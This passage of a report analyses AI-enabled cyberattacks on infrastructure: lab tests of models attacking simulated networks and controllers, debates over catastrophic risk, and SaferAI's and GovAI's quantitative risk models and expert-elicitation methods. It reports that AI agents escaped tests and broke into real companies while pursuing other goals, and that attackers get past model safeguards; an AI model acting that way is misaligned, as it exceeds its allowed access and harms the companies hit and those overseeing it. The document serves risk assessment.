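The lack of attribution isn't strong evidence that AI played no part, since attackers who run downloaded models leave no records with an AI company. Public databases don't help much. In 2025, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reviewed six and found few explicit reports of AI-related attacks on the energy sector. Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025) notes that this may reflect under-reporting. The model the researchers used to sort the entries recognised only 77% of the energy-related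 cases. They did find that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran, had used GPT models to study industrial controllers and had also disrupted industrial systems, but this doesn't establish that the models helped with the disruption.

### What happens in laboratory tests

No public investigation has found an attacker using AI to get from an office network into the controls of a working plant. The evidence that AI could make this possible comes from tests. The most informative are from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds practice networks for models to attack.

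One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office systems. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", contains an industrial control system and requires seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but that failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous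 AI cyber capability advancing?*.

With ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because one success shows that a model can do something, even if ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it succeeds.

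AISI's networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They are small, and the model starts with access, faces no defenders or defensive tools, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The lack of a penalty matters a lot because it lets the model keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). At a real utility, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who might then stop the attacker from trying again.

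*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark published in June 2026, gives some idea of how defences affect AI-enabled attacks. Models completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks, and some got past a computer's built-in defences, but *AgentCyberRange* concludes that they were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely from run to run, they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs when defences were active.

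The American contractor Booz Allen tested models on a more realistic industrial site, a laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models received only the network boundaries and no engineering documents. They achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen set, and in the final test a model took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone that contained the controls, according to Help Net Security.

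The models needed human approval before taking any physical action. This probably affects the result less than it seems to, since approving an action requires no technical skill, but the test can't show what a model would have done unsupervised. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a model from starting a motor. The models often found ways around these obstacles. As in Mexico, they relied mostly on weaknesses that a skilled engineer would have known about, such as default passwords.

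Frenos, an industrial security company, tested only how well AI models plan attacks. It gave ten models a description of a target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and a goal, then checked in a simulation whether each plan would work. The study included 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a full plan and 576 simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

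The 90% in that headline refers to the three best models, which scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian account of the study, also reports that the other three leading commercial models scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. All six averaged 57%. Frenos didn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the low scorers were less able or just refused more often. Even the better models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have.

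| Test | What the models started with | Result | What the setting left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | Access to a small office network | Best model: 6 of 10 attempts | Defenders, security tools, any cost for raising alarms |
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Access to a small network with industrial controls | Best model: 3 of 10 attempts | The same |
| Booz Allen's factory | Network boundaries | All eight objectives | A working plant; physical action without approval |
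| Frenos' planning study | Target details, access, possible actions and a goal | Best three models: about 90% of plans | Finding a target, getting in, carrying out the plan |

Frenos distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeds at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeed. Booz Allen's eight out of eight is a coverage figure. Help Net Security reports no success rate, so a model may have achieved some objectives on every attempt and others only once. AISI's three out of ten is a consistency figure, so the two results could reflect similar ability even though AISI's sounds much less impressive.

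The organisations' interests differ too. AISI has no product to sell, whereas Booz Allen promotes its product Guile as a defence against AI attackers. In a separate study, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen announced that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. In the same study, however, nine leading models all scored zero when Booz Allen gave them a large piece of widely used software with a real flaw they hadn't seen before, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

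That result suggests models are much better at using known weaknesses than at finding new ones, which would matter for worms that depend on elite exploits. But it concerns only one flaw, and another might have been easier. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, which is evidence against a general inability.

Attacks on the inner workings of controllers also remain difficult. In September 2026, the security firm Forescout reported an experiment in which AI helped attack an industrial controller. After the initial break-in, AI produced several working follow-up programs within minutes, but Forescout concluded that substantial barriers remained.

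### The case for and against catastrophe

No publicly known AI-assisted attack comes close to any of the usual thresholds for a catastrophe. GTG-1002 sought information. The attacker in Mexico stole data but failed to reach the water utility's controls, and the agencies that warned about Siemens controllers reported no confirmed disruption. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to base that expectation on what models can do in tests and how fast they are improving.

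AI companies have issued some of the most alarming warnings. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that a "world-shaking cyberattack" in 2026 was "totally possible", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Altman's statement gives no probability, and even very unlikely events are possible. Anthropic's warning is more informative because the company had seen what its model could do, and AISI's tests soon confirmed a large improvement. But "much more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 30%.

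Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, made a better argument in the trade magazine POWER in August 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into real companies as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Simonovich thinks infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near-misses. He says AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover an attack and recover from it.

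The escapes are stronger evidence than AISI's results in one respect, because the victims were real companies with real defences. These incidents show that agents can break into live systems without anyone telling them to. But the best-documented victim, Hugging Face, doesn't operate industrial equipment such as pumps or turbines, so it is about as uncertain as before whether agents that can break into such a company could also cause a regional blackout.

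Most of the sceptics' published arguments are older. Around September 2025, John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer that cyberattacks had historically done limited damage, and that even very large ones usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than the billions NotPetya cost. He also thought that an AI able to break into the most important infrastructure would be "very close to AGI", meaning an AI that matches people across most kinds of work, because it would have to use so many different skills autonomously in unfamiliar surroundings.

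In the same article, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said that when people told an AI to break into a network, the results weren't great. That was fair at the time but is no longer accurate. By May 2026, a model could take over AISI's simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that pace, the tasks become about six times longer in a year, so any observation about what AI can't do needs a date.

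Halstead's argument about past damage has held up better, because nothing in 2026 contradicts it. But it is based on attackers who didn't have these models. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, made this objection in Transformer, arguing that without a record of how such systems behave, people may feel safer than they are. She is right that the old record can't rule out a new kind of attack, but that doesn't make the attack likely, and her argument would apply equally to any new technology.

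Schneier's strongest argument is that defenders gain in the long run because the flaws they fix stay fixed. He imagined that within ten years AI might catch most flaws before software reached its users, though he called the period before then "kind of scary". The argument applies best to software that updates itself. Key4biz points out that industrial equipment has to keep running, and that operators can't always update it or even test it without risk. If fixes take years to reach a power station, attackers can keep using flaws that the manufacturer has already corrected. How much AI helps defenders of infrastructure may therefore depend more on how quickly utilities can install fixes than on the models.

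The main obstacle to a catastrophic grid attack is coordination across many sites, which none of these arguments addresses. Every test described above involved a single network, and most had no defenders who could respond. AISI is building networks with active defences. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems. Results from either project could change the grades below, which use GRADE's four levels to rate the evidence rather than the likelihood of an attack.

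| Claim | Best evidence | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI for much of the technical work in real intrusions | Files from the Mexican campaign; OpenAI's partial confirmation | High | Proof that the investigators misread the files |
| AI makes attackers much faster | Dragos' comparison with other attacks; Booz Allen's test | Moderate | A trial that compares teams with and without AI |
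| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work for GTG-1002 | Anthropic's analysis of its own records | Low | An outside review of the records and the counting method |
| Attackers have used AI-written scripts on exposed controllers | The NSA advisory | Moderate | Confirmation from a victim or from Siemens; an account of how the agencies identified AI's role |
| AI can reach industrial controls in a test network without active defenders | AISI's Cooling Tower; Booz Allen's factory | High | More attempts, which would show how reliably it can do so |
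| AI has taken an attacker from an office network into a working plant's controls | One known attempt, which failed | Very low | A published investigation of an attack that succeeded |
| AI helped cause the 2026 disruptions of water utilities and the British power plant | None made public | Very low | Forensic findings or an AI company's records |
| AI enables a catastrophic attack on infrastructure | Argument, expert judgement and tests on single networks | Very low | Tests against several defended sites at once; an AI-assisted attack that disrupts several utilities |

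## Turning a scenario into a quantitative risk model

Even if the evidence for a catastrophic attack deserves a grade of "very low", a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. That decision requires an estimate of how often such an attack would happen and how much damage it would do. A quantitative risk model splits a scenario into parts, puts a number on each part and combines the numbers. SaferAI and GovAI have each published such a model for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

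### SaferAI's four factors

SaferAI's model, published in December 2025, calculates the expected harm from one type of attack in one year:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculate the yearly damage from ransomware attacks on small companies. They estimate that, without useful AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

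The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success for each ATT&CK tactic the attack needs. For example, the group has a 65% chance of spreading through the network, a 90% chance of collecting the data it wants and an 80% chance of locking the victim's files. Multiplying those three gives 47%, and the other tactics lower it to 6.4%.

The damage figure consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. That average is uncertain because security firms' figures for the typical payment ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million, and one firm asked companies only about their worst attack.

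Murray and colleagues also checked their numbers against worldwide ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the people in these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is useful, but a model with twice as many attempts and half the chance of success would give the same total.

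### From a test score to an attack

SaferAI's risk model relies on experts to estimate, from an AI model's test scores, how many more criminal groups it will attract, because nobody can measure that number. The team reviewed more than 20 hacking benchmarks and kept two. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

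The team paired each factor in the model with one of the two benchmarks. For example, it paired breaking into a network with BountyBench, and locking files with Cybench, which includes puzzles about encryption. Estimators then estimated the value each factor would have if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Human experts made these estimates for ransomware against small companies, and language models playing the part of experts made them for all nine scenarios.

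Some pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, although several scenarios begin with deception. The risk model ties ransom size to Cybench because better encryption might give the criminals more leverage, but Murray and colleagues doubt that either benchmark is very informative about ransom size.

Placing a real AI system on the difficulty scale requires another rough assumption. The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues knew of came from a system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47 from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14, plus three harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

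They ran the model for two levels of AI. "State of the art" meant the best systems of October 2025, and "saturated" meant an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The lower level is already out of date because models became much better at writing exploits in 2026, as Halstead and Righetti point out.

### How a Bayesian network combines the estimates

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows what depends on what. Each node has probabilities that depend on the values of the nodes pointing to it.

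Take an invented network for the water utility. There is a 60% chance that the attackers have a strong AI model. If they do, they have a 30% chance of reaching the control system and, once there, a 50% chance of stopping the pumps. Without the model, these chances are 10% and 20%. The overall chance that the pumps stop is:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.098, or 9.8%

If the utility learns that the attackers don't have the model, the estimate drops to 2%. If the pumps stop, analysts can also work backward and raise the probability that the attackers had the model from 60% to 92% (0.09 ÷ 0.098).

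In SaferAI's network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, so choosing a score selects the matching estimate for every factor at once. When an attacker must complete several steps, the network multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous step. When either of two independent methods would be enough, it calculates the probability that at least one works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, two methods that work 30% and 40% of the time give a 58% chance of success.

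The estimators supplied ranges rather than single numbers, which are hard to multiply directly, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one estimator, draws a random value for each factor from that estimator's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, 100,000 for small-company ransomware. Drawing from one estimator at a time keeps a pessimist's high numbers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's low ones.

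These are the results from the language-model estimators for that scenario:

| | AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | State of the art | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| | Saturated | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | State of the art | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| | Saturated | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Expected annual harm | State of the art | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
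| | Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million in harm calculated for a world without AI and the $103 million most likely harm with state-of-the-art AI are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness does not show that AI adds nothing. The first is the product of best guesses, while the second is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is well above it. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing averages, which depend heavily on the high end of the range.

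The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. This range reflects the estimators' uncertainty about losses in an average year. Actual losses would also vary from year to year by chance.

### What the SaferAI model found

State-of-the-art AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the one where an amateur sends deceptive business emails. Saturated AI raised the estimates much further.

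The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The explanation in the language models' output was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop seems to come from the method. The baseline ranges for some factors were wide and lopsided, and the language models often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even when they predicted that AI would make little difference. The finding that AI reduces the risk of espionage by a leading state therefore deserves very little weight.

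SaferAI also worked out how much each factor contributed to each change. In a model that multiplies its factors, a factor's share of the change is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it grows. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled their chance of success, total harm would rise sixfold, with the number of attackers accounting for 39% of the change (log 2 ÷ log 6) and their chance of success for 61%. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the estimators thought more attempts would attract more police attention.

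The two infrastructure scenarios are the closest to a catastrophe. In the smaller one, a state cuts power to tens of thousands of customers for hours or days. In the larger one, it switches off about 30 substations in three regions at once, which takes three to five gigawatts of demand off the grid. The estimated harm rose in both scenarios with state-of-the-art AI. For the larger scenario, however, the language models' responses consistently indicated that such AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that saturated AI probably could.

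Between those two levels of AI, the number of attackers rose faster for large utilities than for small ones, which Murray and colleagues read as a possible sign that AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. But the number of successful attacks rose more slowly, which suggests that many of the new attackers would fail.

They describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the model can still help with comparisons, such as which defence to strengthen first. That is reasonable when the differences are large, but less so when the language models' tendencies could reverse the comparison, as in the espionage scenario.

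Expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones, which is the distinction a planner for catastrophes most needs. Suppose that five states each try to black out a region once every five years, with a 10% chance of success and $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year (5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion), about the same as for ransomware against small companies. But the ransomware harm is spread over 128 incidents a year, while the blackout harm comes from a regional emergency about once a decade. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that modelling rare extreme losses separately would probably make the estimates more accurate.

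### GovAI's worm model

GovAI's model has fewer parts because Halstead and Righetti think data-damaging worms have one main bottleneck, the elite exploit. For each class of actor, the model multiplies capability by willingness to get *p*, the chance that someone in the class releases a worm that year. It then calculates:

expected damage = (1 − ∏(1 − *p*)) × damages

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each (1 − *p*) is the chance that a class does not release a worm, so their product is the chance that none of them does. Subtracting the product from one gives the chance of at least one worm.

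With invented values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 for three classes, the chance of at least one worm is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98), or 0.162. If a worm causes $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1.6 billion a year. To find the marginal risk, the analyst runs the model again with AI and subtracts this baseline. Suppose AI raises capability as follows and leaves willingness alone:

| Class of actor | Capability without AI | Capability with AI | Willingness | *p* without AI | *p* with AI |
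|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mid-tier states | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Individual hackers | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The chance of at least one worm rises to 0.377 and the expected damage to $3.8 billion, so the marginal risk is about $2.1 billion a year. Individual hackers would account for $1.5 billion of this, although they were previously the least dangerous class.

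Using their own inputs, Halstead and Righetti estimate the marginal risk at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. This estimate counts only the first major worm each year, because the formula gives the chance of at least one attack.

The model is easy to read, but its results depend heavily on the single number for each class. The quarter of hackers in that scenario could number 2,500 or 25,000. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 22% for the smaller group and 92% for the larger. At $10 billion per worm, the expected damage would be $2.2 billion or $9.2 billion.

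The structure would suit the grid attack in GovAI's other study poorly, because the word "capability" would have to cover many different skills.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

When an attack has many steps, small errors in the estimate for each step produce large errors in the overall probability. A ten-step attack succeeds 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but only 11% of the time if each step works 80% of the time. Few experts could say with confidence whether a state's hackers succeed at a given step 80% or 90% of the time, yet the difference changes the estimated risk by a factor of about three.

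Simple multiplication also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but a team that is good at one step is usually good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at 99% of steps and the other half at 81%. The average is still 90%, but the average chance of completing ten steps is 51% rather than 35%. SaferAI's network accounts for some of this correlation, because every step depends on the AI's benchmark score and on the step before, but it doesn't account for differences between attackers of the same class.

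The four main factors can also move together. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, so the number of attackers rises along with the damage. A critic asked about this dependence in response to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post in which SaferAI explains its method. SaferAI's team agreed that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. They could model the links, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each one, and poor estimates might make the results worse.

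The actors in the worm model are not independent. The Shadow Brokers' leak, for example, gave the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya exploits at the same time. With the invented values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, the chance of at least one worm in a year is between 0.10, if the classes' attacks coincide as often as possible, and 0.17, if they never fall in the same year. The expected damage is therefore between $1 billion and $1.7 billion, so this dependence matters less than an error in the number of capable hackers.

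A bigger omission from SaferAI's model is how defenders respond. The model lets attackers use AI but holds defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. The critic argued that this could mislead because companies that lose money spend more on security, the easiest victims run out, governments step in once the damage is visible, and software makers use AI to find their own flaws. Most of these effects would lower the long-run risk, though the discovery of many new flaws could raise it if users install fixes slowly. SaferAI's team said the biggest drawback of its models for now is probably that they are static.

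The model also assumes that attackers get full use of the AI, whatever safeguards the developer has built in. Murray and colleagues say another factor could represent the chance of getting past the safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards.

Multiplying a baseline also fails for attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If the baseline number of such attacks is zero, any multiple of it is still zero, so the analyst has to invent the new number.

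### Many small estimates or one large one

The critic mainly objected that the quantitative risk model might be unnecessary. An analyst could instead describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the expected annual damage. The experts can take account of defenders, profits and government action without writing them down.

SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. They also cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 that supported splitting a question up. They conceded that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. They also don't know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains once the answers are combined.

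The team added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic reasonably replied that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI's team thought some of the disagreement about totals comes from experts picturing different scenarios, which is also plausible.

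Suppose an expert splits an estimate into four parts to be multiplied together, and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four (2^√4). Splitting is then worthwhile if the expert's direct estimate would be off by more than that. But if a shared mistake, such as forgetting about defenders, pushes all four errors in the same direction, the product will be off by a factor of 16.

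A middle option is to divide the risk into only a few terms. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which estimates each step of the attack. A three-term model has fewer estimates to get wrong, but a utility can't tell from a change in the result which step of the attack to defend.

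The best argument for detailed models is that people can use them to see what evidence would change the estimate, and whether to spend money on better passwords or better backups. A direct estimate of $2 billion a year may well be closer to the truth than a detailed model's, but it doesn't help with either question.

Detailed models and experts' direct estimates work best as checks on each other. Halstead and Righetti used both, and the direct estimates in their survey suggested that elite exploits from AI would multiply the risk from worms by three to five. SaferAI's team would like to use both too, but has not yet had the time or the money to pay experts. If a detailed model gave $200 million a year and the same experts directly estimated $2 billion, the analyst should look for a route to harm that the model left out, or a fear that the experts can't justify.

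### Thresholds for risk instead of capability

AI developers mostly decide when to add safeguards based on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the companies' published rules. Amazon's threshold is a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. The start-up Magic sets numerical thresholds, such as a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown flaws, but these also describe capability. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge cyber risk but set no threshold for it.

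A company can use a capability threshold to decide whether its model needs safeguards, but it needs an estimate of expected damage to work out how strong they should be. Suppose a model would add $5 billion a year of expected damage if anyone could use it freely, and the highest acceptable figure is $1 billion. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 80% of the added damage.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. A network can combine benchmark scores with incident reports and evidence about attackers and defences, and analysts can update it as each of these changes. The estimated risk could therefore cross a threshold without any change in the AI model, for instance because criminals had found a way around its safeguards, which a threshold based on capability alone would miss.

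The paper works through the example of AI-assisted phishing but doesn't propose an actual number. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of data. But success with phishing wouldn't show that the method works for a regional blackout, where data is so scarce that most of the probabilities in the network would be guesses.

Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nuclear regulators use a limit of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

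The nuclear industry's first full risk study, in 1975, drew fierce criticism, and regulators partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that most of the danger came from seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident later in 1979 began with such faults. SaferAI's team hopes that early AI risk models will be similarly useful despite their errors. The comparison is limited because engineers can count how often valves fail, whereas attackers look for new methods when defenders block the old ones.

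A numerical threshold also has to specify which statistic it applies to. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario with state-of-the-art AI, the most likely harm is $103 million a year, but the 95th percentile is $1.75 billion. Under a $1 billion limit, the scenario would pass if regulators used the most likely value and fail if they allowed no more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. The stricter rule makes more sense for catastrophes, but it gives developers a reason to report narrow ranges. Regulators would therefore need someone other than the developer to supply or check the estimates.

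## How expert judgements are gathered and combined

Most of the numbers in SaferAI's and GovAI's risk models are someone's judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting such judgements and recording how uncertain they are. The structure matters because people's answers depend on the wording of the question, what they have just read and who speaks first.

### Writing a question that has an answer

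A question is resolvable if people who disagree about the answer today would have to agree on it after the deadline. "How likely is a major AI-enabled worm?" isn't resolvable, because it has no date and people can argue about what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled". Halstead and Righetti's question, about a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage in 2026, is much better but still leaves room for argument. The methods they considered put NotPetya's damage between $2.6 billion and about $17 billion, so an exact repeat of NotPetya could count as a yes or a no depending on the method. A question writer can avoid this by naming in advance whose damage estimate will decide the answer.

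Question wording also needs to be tested on people. Before the main survey, Halstead and Righetti twice gave draft questions to a few experts and superforecasters (people who scored highly in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and rewrote the questions after seeing how the testers had interpreted them.

SaferAI's question was harder to answer because it described the attackers' AI only by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. Murray and colleagues specified that the AI would solve that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, and would usually fail at harder ones. Experts had to infer what else such an AI could do. Real AI systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones, so none will match this description and nobody will ever be able to score the experts' answers.

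### Briefing people without steering them

Experts need background information, but people's estimates drift towards any number they have recently seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To avoid this, Halstead and Righetti sent their respondents a 16-page version of a draft report, after removing their own probabilities and the reasons for them.

A briefing can still influence respondents through its argument after its numbers are removed. The survey found broad agreement that elite exploits are much harder to develop than the rest of a worm, but the respondents had just read a briefing on a threat model built around elite exploits. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had read no briefing, or had also read a criticism of the threat model.

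Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shared the full report, including their estimates, because they couldn't tell why some respondents disagreed with them. An analyst could share such estimates and still get independent answers by surveying respondents once before they see the numbers and again afterwards.

SaferAI's experts were estimating a change from a baseline, so they had to know the baseline and couldn't avoid an anchor. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure that was a third of it.

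### Asking for ranges

When people give a range and say they are 90% sure it contains the true value, they are usually right much less than 90% of the time. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which SaferAI used, is meant to reduce this overconfidence by asking experts for four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

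Suppose an expert thinks that between five and 20 criminal groups would attempt some attack, with a best guess of ten, and is 50% confident in that range. Another expert might give a range with 90% confidence, so the analyst has to convert both to the same confidence level before comparing them. A common rule scales the distance from the best guess to each end of the range in proportion to the confidence level. To convert the first expert's range from 50% to 80%, the analyst multiplies both distances by 1.6, giving a range of two to 26 groups.

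The rule is crude and can produce a negative number of groups when the range is wide. SaferAI instead fitted each expert's answers with a curve that couldn't go below zero. Murray and colleagues treated the best guess as the most likely value rather than the average, because experts tend to report the most likely value whatever an analyst asks for.

### Discussing and re-estimating

Analysts at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds.

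In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after five questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. The correct number is unknown, so the trial shows that the method brought the answers closer together, but not that it made them more accurate. Experts may change their answers because they have learned a fact they had missed, or because they don't like disagreeing with the group.

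IDEA is a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to each other, with a facilitator, between two private rounds of estimates. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. If two experts' estimates still differ by a factor of ten after they have made sure that they mean the same attack, the disagreement is itself a result to report.

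The third well-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It relies less on discussion and more on testing, giving more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries | Open discussion between rounds | Not required |
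| Typical answer | A number, sometimes with a range | Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| How the analyst combines answers | Usually the median | Usually an equal-weight average | An average weighted by test scores |
| Main danger | People conform to the group | One persuasive speaker moves everyone | Test questions measure the wrong skill |

The methods don't exclude each other. An analyst could run an IDEA discussion and then weight the second-round estimates by test scores.

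### Averages, medians and weights

The choice of average can matter more than the choice of protocol. Suppose five experts give the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack as 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The median, 2%, implies an expected loss of $200 million a year, while the mean, 9.8%, implies $980 million. The median protects the result from one careless answer, but it also ignores how high the fifth estimate is, even though that expert may know something the others don't. For a rare catastrophe, the analyst should at least report both averages and find out why the fifth expert said 40%.

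The usual argument for combining estimates is that individual errors cancel out. Halstead and Righetti say that both random and systematic errors tend to cancel. But systematic errors can cancel out only if they differ from person to person, so a bias that everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI improves, remains in the combined estimate.

Cooke's method assumes that some experts are better than others at estimating uncertain quantities. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for perhaps ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. In cybersecurity, a test question might be how many software flaws a government added last quarter to its list of those being actively exploited.

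Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* stands for the observed shares for the expert being scored, *p* for the ideal shares and *N* for the number of questions, then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability of a value at least that large.

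Experts with narrower ranges get higher information scores. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The following example uses ten test questions, a cut-off of 0.05, and invented information scores.

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
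|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% |

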